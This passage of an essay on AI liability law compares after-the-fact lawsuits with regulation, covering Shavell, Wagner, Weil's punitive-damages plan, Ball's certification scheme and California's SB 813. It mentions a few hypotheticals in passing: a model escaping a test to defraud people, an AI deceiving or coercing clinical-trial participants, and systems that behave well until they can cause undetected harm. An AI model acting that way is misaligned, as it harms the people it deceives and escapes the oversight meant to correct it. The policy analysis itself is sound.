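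Even this proposal required someone seeking evidence to present facts supporting a plausible claim for compensation for damage an AI system had already caused, so people who were only at risk could not have used it.

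## Economic arguments about liability that follows harm

Most ways of getting access to a company's files are available only after someone has suffered a loss. This delay might matter less than it seems if companies take care because they expect lawsuits. Economists have compared this pressure with the main alternative, safety rules that a regulator sets in advance.

### Shavell's four factors

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations that help decide whether liability or regulation works better: whether officials or companies know more about the risk, whether a company could pay for all the harm it caused, whether anyone would sue, and how much each system costs to run. Knowledge and running costs usually favour liability, while the other two favour regulation.

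Companies usually know their own operations better than officials do. Liability lets them choose their own precautions and makes them pay for any harm that results. AI developers also seem to know more than officials, because they run most of the tests on their models, but their advantage is smaller than a brewery's, for example, because they do not fully understand how the models work.

A regulator spends money inspecting companies that would never have hurt anyone, while courts deal only with accidents. Lawsuits are expensive, though. Ball (2025) reports in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that about half of the money from tort litigation reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal programme for vaccine injuries. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so inspecting them all would be fairly cheap.

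Companies' limited ability to pay is a strong argument against relying on liability. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil, a law professor, says insurance policies tend to cover at most about $10 billion. At the US Department of Transportation's value of $13.2 million per life, that would cover about 760 deaths.

Shavell's remaining factor is the chance that nobody sues, which is high when a harm is spread thinly across many people, slow to appear or hard to trace. If a thief uses an AI model to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*. A large enough catastrophe might also prevent lawsuits by leaving no working courts.

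Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, concluded that neither liability nor regulation alone leads to the right precautions, and that using both is generally better. In an earlier version of this comparison, a 1983 working paper, he wrote that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment ought to face direct constraints. AI activities that carry catastrophic risk seem to belong in that group.

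### Expecting a lawsuit

The best reply to the worry about closed files is that companies anticipate lawsuits. Suppose an engineer reports that a model can shut off a town's pumps. If the company ignores her and someone later uses the model to do it, her report becomes the plaintiff's best exhibit, as Firestone's 1977 memo on waste disposal did. The company therefore has a reason to fix the model now, even though no outsider has read the report.

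Van der Merwe and colleagues add that courts treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, so a developer that is less careful than its rivals takes a legal risk before anything goes wrong. Litigation is slow and expensive even for a company that wins.

There is historical evidence that companies respond to the prospect of liability. Ball describes how, by the 1980s, makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment were struggling to afford insurance because nobody could predict what juries would award. This is evidence that liability creates a strong incentive, but not necessarily a good one, because a company that stops making vaccines has not made them safer.

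The incentive should work reasonably well for harms a company can afford. If an attack on one water utility made 50 people ill, they would sue, and a large developer could pay. The incentive works badly for the catastrophe described earlier, with a 2% chance of ten million deaths. At $13.2 million per life, those deaths would be a loss of $132 trillion, but a developer with OpenAI's valuation can lose no more than $852 billion.

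| | The public | The developer |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the catastrophe happens | $132 trillion | $852 billion at most |
| Average loss at a 2% chance | $2.64 trillion | $17 billion |
| Benefit of cutting the chance to 1% | $1.32 trillion | $8.5 billion |

If cutting the chance of catastrophe to 1% required a delay that cost the developer $50 billion, the developer would lose money by waiting, even though the public would gain 26 times the cost of the delay. The executives would presumably not want to cause a catastrophe, and might die in it themselves. Weil argues on AXRP that these concerns matter far less to them than eight billion deaths matter to the world.

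### Reasons not to find out

The deterrence argument also assumes that a company wants to know about its hazards. The law professor Wendy Wagner disputed this in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997). A person who blames a chemical for her illness has to prove that it caused the illness, and the manufacturer is often the only party able to pay for the research early on. If the manufacturer does the research and finds a hazard, it helps future plaintiffs who might otherwise never be able to prove their case.

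Suppose a safety study costs $5 million and has a 10% chance of finding a hazard that would cause $200 million of harm. Removing the hazard would cost $30 million. Without the study, injured people would recover only a tenth of their losses, because they could rarely prove causation.

- If the company does the study and removes any hazard, it pays $5 million plus 10% of $30 million, or $8 million on average.
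- If it skips the study, it pays 10% of $20 million, or $2 million on average, while the public suffers an average of $20 million in harm.

The company saves $6 million by staying ignorant. Wagner proposed making it easier for plaintiffs to prove causation when a manufacturer has not done basic safety testing, which would remove most of that saving.

Her argument only partly fits AI developers. They have commercial reasons to test what their models can do, since customers want capable models, and a jury might decide that releasing a powerful model without testing it was negligent. The argument is stronger for research that customers don't ask for and rivals don't do, such as tracking how years of talking to a chatbot affect lonely people. It also applies to records. A developer that deletes its logs quickly makes it harder for a victim to show that an attacker used its model, and employees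 who expect lawyers to read their messages may write less down.

Regulation does not fully solve the problem. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found "strategic overlooking" of inconvenient knowledge behind formal compliance procedures in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. An official who relies on a company's paperwork can miss whatever the company prefers not to investigate.

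### Charging for the disaster that did not happen

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes a plan with three main parts to make developers pay for risks that are too large for them to cover.

Weil would first apply strict liability to training and deploying advanced models, by treating both as abnormally dangerous activities. Under negligence law, a plaintiff has to identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take, which is difficult when nobody knows how to make these models safe. Courts also tend not to ask whether the developer should have built the model at all. On the AXRP podcast, he compares this to a crash in which a jury asks whether the driver was speeding, but not whether she needed such a heavy car.

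Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance. Company leaders who think the danger is imaginary would then have to convince an insurer, which would lose money if it wrongly agreed. He would start with a low estimate of how much harm is insurable and raise it for any developer that could show it had a larger policy.

When a model causes a small injury in a way that could have been far worse, the developer would pay the victim's losses plus punitive damages for a share of the uninsurable harm it had risked. Suppose a victim loses $1 million because of conduct that also carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $100 billion loss. The average cost of that larger risk is $100 billion ÷ 10,000, or $10 million, so the developer would owe $11 million.

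This assumes that the conduct leads to exactly one successful lawsuit. If the chance of such a suit were only one in four, the award would have to add $40 million for the developer to face the full cost of the risk beforehand. If the conduct led to 20 successful suits, each award would have to add $500,000.

Weil would also vary the award by how closely the two harms are related. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. Measures that would have stopped this deception might also prevent a much worse one, so the punitive damages should be high. A chatbot's simple factual error about a drug dose would justify much less.

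Such a rule would probably also make discovery more useful. Adam Raine's parents could hardly demand OpenAI's tests for biological weapons risks. But if damages depended on how much worse things could have been, even a plaintiff with a modest injury would need the developer's own estimates of related dangers, including potential disasters, and could gain a right to see them.

The proposal would require large changes to the law. Punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness, and Weil doubts that courts will drop this requirement on their own, so he looks mainly to legislatures. The Constitution also limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that they should seldom be more than nine times the compensation. The award in the example is ten times the compensation, and a 1 in 1,000 risk would raise it to a hundred times. In *Philip Morris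 v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that a jury cannot use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people who are not part of the case. Weil thinks a statute that gave developers clear warning might resolve some of these concerns.

Juries would also have to choose between experts who disagreed enormously about the risk. Weil answers that juries only need to be roughly right on average, because developers respond to what they expect to pay. This is plausible if juries' overestimates and underestimates balance out, but nobody knows whether they would.

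### Near misses that injure nobody

Weil's plan still requires an injured plaintiff. If a developer finds that its model can disable a water utility but nobody uses it to do so, a court has no compensation to add punitive damages to, and the resident is no better off.

The break-in at Hugging Face is closer to the kind of case Weil has in mind. Punitive damages for the larger danger might have made a lawsuit against OpenAI worthwhile, or might only have let Hugging Face demand more in a private settlement.

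Weil argues that his plan could work with few injuries or even none. If developers expect an expensive small accident to come before a large one, they will try to prevent both. He accepts that this fails for dangers that give no warning. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, worries about AI systems that either behave well or do serious damage and get away with it. Weil replies that such a system, or one very like it, would probably fail visibly first, but concedes that other policies would be necessary if it did not. He also worries that developers might remove the small failures that lead to lawsuits without addressing the catastrophic risk.

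Large awards could also encourage companies to hide near misses. In American aviation, by contrast, a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation to a confidential NASA system can usually avoid a fine or suspension if there was no accident. This approach makes sense if investigators need to learn about many small errors. But confidential reports are of little use to a plaintiff, so if a legislature copied the system for AI, experts would learn about problems before the public did.

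### Ball's case against governing through lawsuits

Ball, a policy analyst, thinks a developer could and probably should face liability if its model escaped from a test and began defrauding people. He objects to making developers pay when their customers misuse a model.

Ball compares AI to the telephone and electricity networks. A fraud victim cannot sue the phone company just because the fraudster called her, since almost any crime can involve a phone. Tort law usually limits liability to foreseeable harms, but Ball thinks this limit would do little to protect AI developers, because people can use intelligence for nearly anything. He imagines someone who discovers a spring whose water gives apes human intelligence and then becomes liable for everything people ever do with that intelligence.

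He also has practical objections:

- Developers who publish their models' weights would face something like strict liability, since a developer that keeps control of its model can always do more to prevent misuse.
- Plaintiffs would sue whoever has the most money. When a Chinese startup released an agent called Manus, which ran on models from Anthropic and Alibaba, Anthropic would have been the easiest target for anyone it harmed.
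- Judges and juries without technical training would write the first safety standards, and the accidents that happened to reach trial would determine the subjects. Ball fears that one bad ruling could set back American developers in their competition with China.

Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow, adds that a juror might have to decide whether the safety tests a company chose ten years earlier were reasonable, and that by then the verdict would be little help to developers deciding what to do next.

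The comparison with telephones is less convincing than the practical objections. Unlike a phone company, which does not decide what callers can say, an AI developer trains its model to refuse some requests and can monitor how people use it. Ball himself lists such monitoring among the safeguards that only a developer can take primary responsibility for. Van der Merwe and colleagues agree with him that lawsuits are a poor substitute for regulation, but would keep both, partly because companies would find it harder to influence many courts than one agency.

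Ball proposes that the government license and audit private organisations, which would certify developers that meet their safety standards and check each developer every year. In exchange, a certified developer would be immune from tort suits over misuse by others, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

This would give the resident less access to the files than she has now. If someone attacked her water utility with a certified model, she would have to allege recklessness or worse before she could begin discovery. But experts might have examined the dangerous capability years before the attack. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how demanding those experts are. Developers would choose among competing certifiers and might favour lenient ones, so Ball would let the government revoke the licence of any certifier that ignored violations.

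### Records kept before harm

Kierans and colleagues propose that developers document their safety decisions from the start of training. The record would include what the developers expected the model to do, which risks they accepted and why, and any unexpected abilities that emerged. Auditors would examine the model during development, and developers would have a plan for stopping if the risk became unacceptable.

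Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards already have some legal force. In a 1932 case, a court found a tugboat company negligent for not equipping its boats with working radios, although few tugboat companies did so at the time. By the same reasoning, they think a developer with no plan to halt a dangerous project is already breaching its duty of care, because federal guidance on managing AI risks recommends having such a plan. That seems too confident, since the guidance is voluntary and a court might not treat a single recommendation as the minimum. Even if they are right, a breach leads to liability only once it causes damage.

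Their proposal is a better answer to Wagner's problem. If courts and insurers expected a complete safety record, a company would gain little by avoiding tests, because a missing test would count against it. The record would also exist by the time an injured plaintiff asked for it. To encourage developers to take part, they suggest federal certification with a cap on liability like the one in the Price-Anderson Act. But a cap also weakens a company's incentive to prevent accidents whose damages would exceed it, so the certifier would have to be strict enough to compensate.

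### State bills and laws

Most American legislation on AI liability has come from the states. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill with a ten-year moratorium on much state regulation of AI, but the Senate removed that part.

| Measure | Effect on lawsuits | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 316 | Defendants cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own | In force since January 2026 |
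| California AB 621 | Extends liability for nonconsensual deepfakes to some service providers | Signed in October 2025 |
| Rhode Island S0358 | Would let injured people who were not users sue even a careful developer | In a Senate committee in June 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | Leaves penalties to the attorney general | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 813 | Makes certain safety audits relevant evidence in suits over harm | Signed on 9 September 2026 |

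Rhode Island's bill is the closest of these to Weil's first step. According to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), a developer would be liable if its model did something to a non-user that would count as negligent or intentional if a human did it. Where a claim normally depends on the defendant's state of mind, the court would presume that the AI had that state of mind unless the developer proved otherwise. The New York law became weaker on its way through the legislature. The version pending in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, ten times the maximums in the final law.

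California's SB 813 began as something close to Ball's proposal. California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the bill's source, and AI Frontiers reports that the bill originally offered a liability shield to developers that met third-party standards. The legislature removed the shield.

The statute reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) creates state-approved auditors called independent verification organisations. Developers do not have to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI model, an audit under an approved standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Failing to meet a standard does not create liability by itself.

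The Mondaq article *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* says the exact meaning of the audit clause is unclear, but that courts may treat an audit as a point in the developer's favour. An audit could also help a plaintiff, because a developer that cited it as proof of care would have trouble withholding the auditor's report, which might describe problems the developer never fixed. A companion law, AB 1405, requires auditors to keep their reports for at least ten years. But the audit clause applies only in suits alleging that an AI system caused harm, so it gives the resident nothing to use beforehand.

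SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, but the state still has to write the criteria for approving auditors. An executive order that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 18 September moved the deadline for those criteria from January 2028 to May 2027. It also asked officials to recommend by 16 November 2026 whether approved auditors should work inside the leading AI companies. The law requires each approved auditor to send the legislature an annual report, but only on its methods, funding and governance, so an auditor that found the resident's water utility at risk would not have to include that finding.
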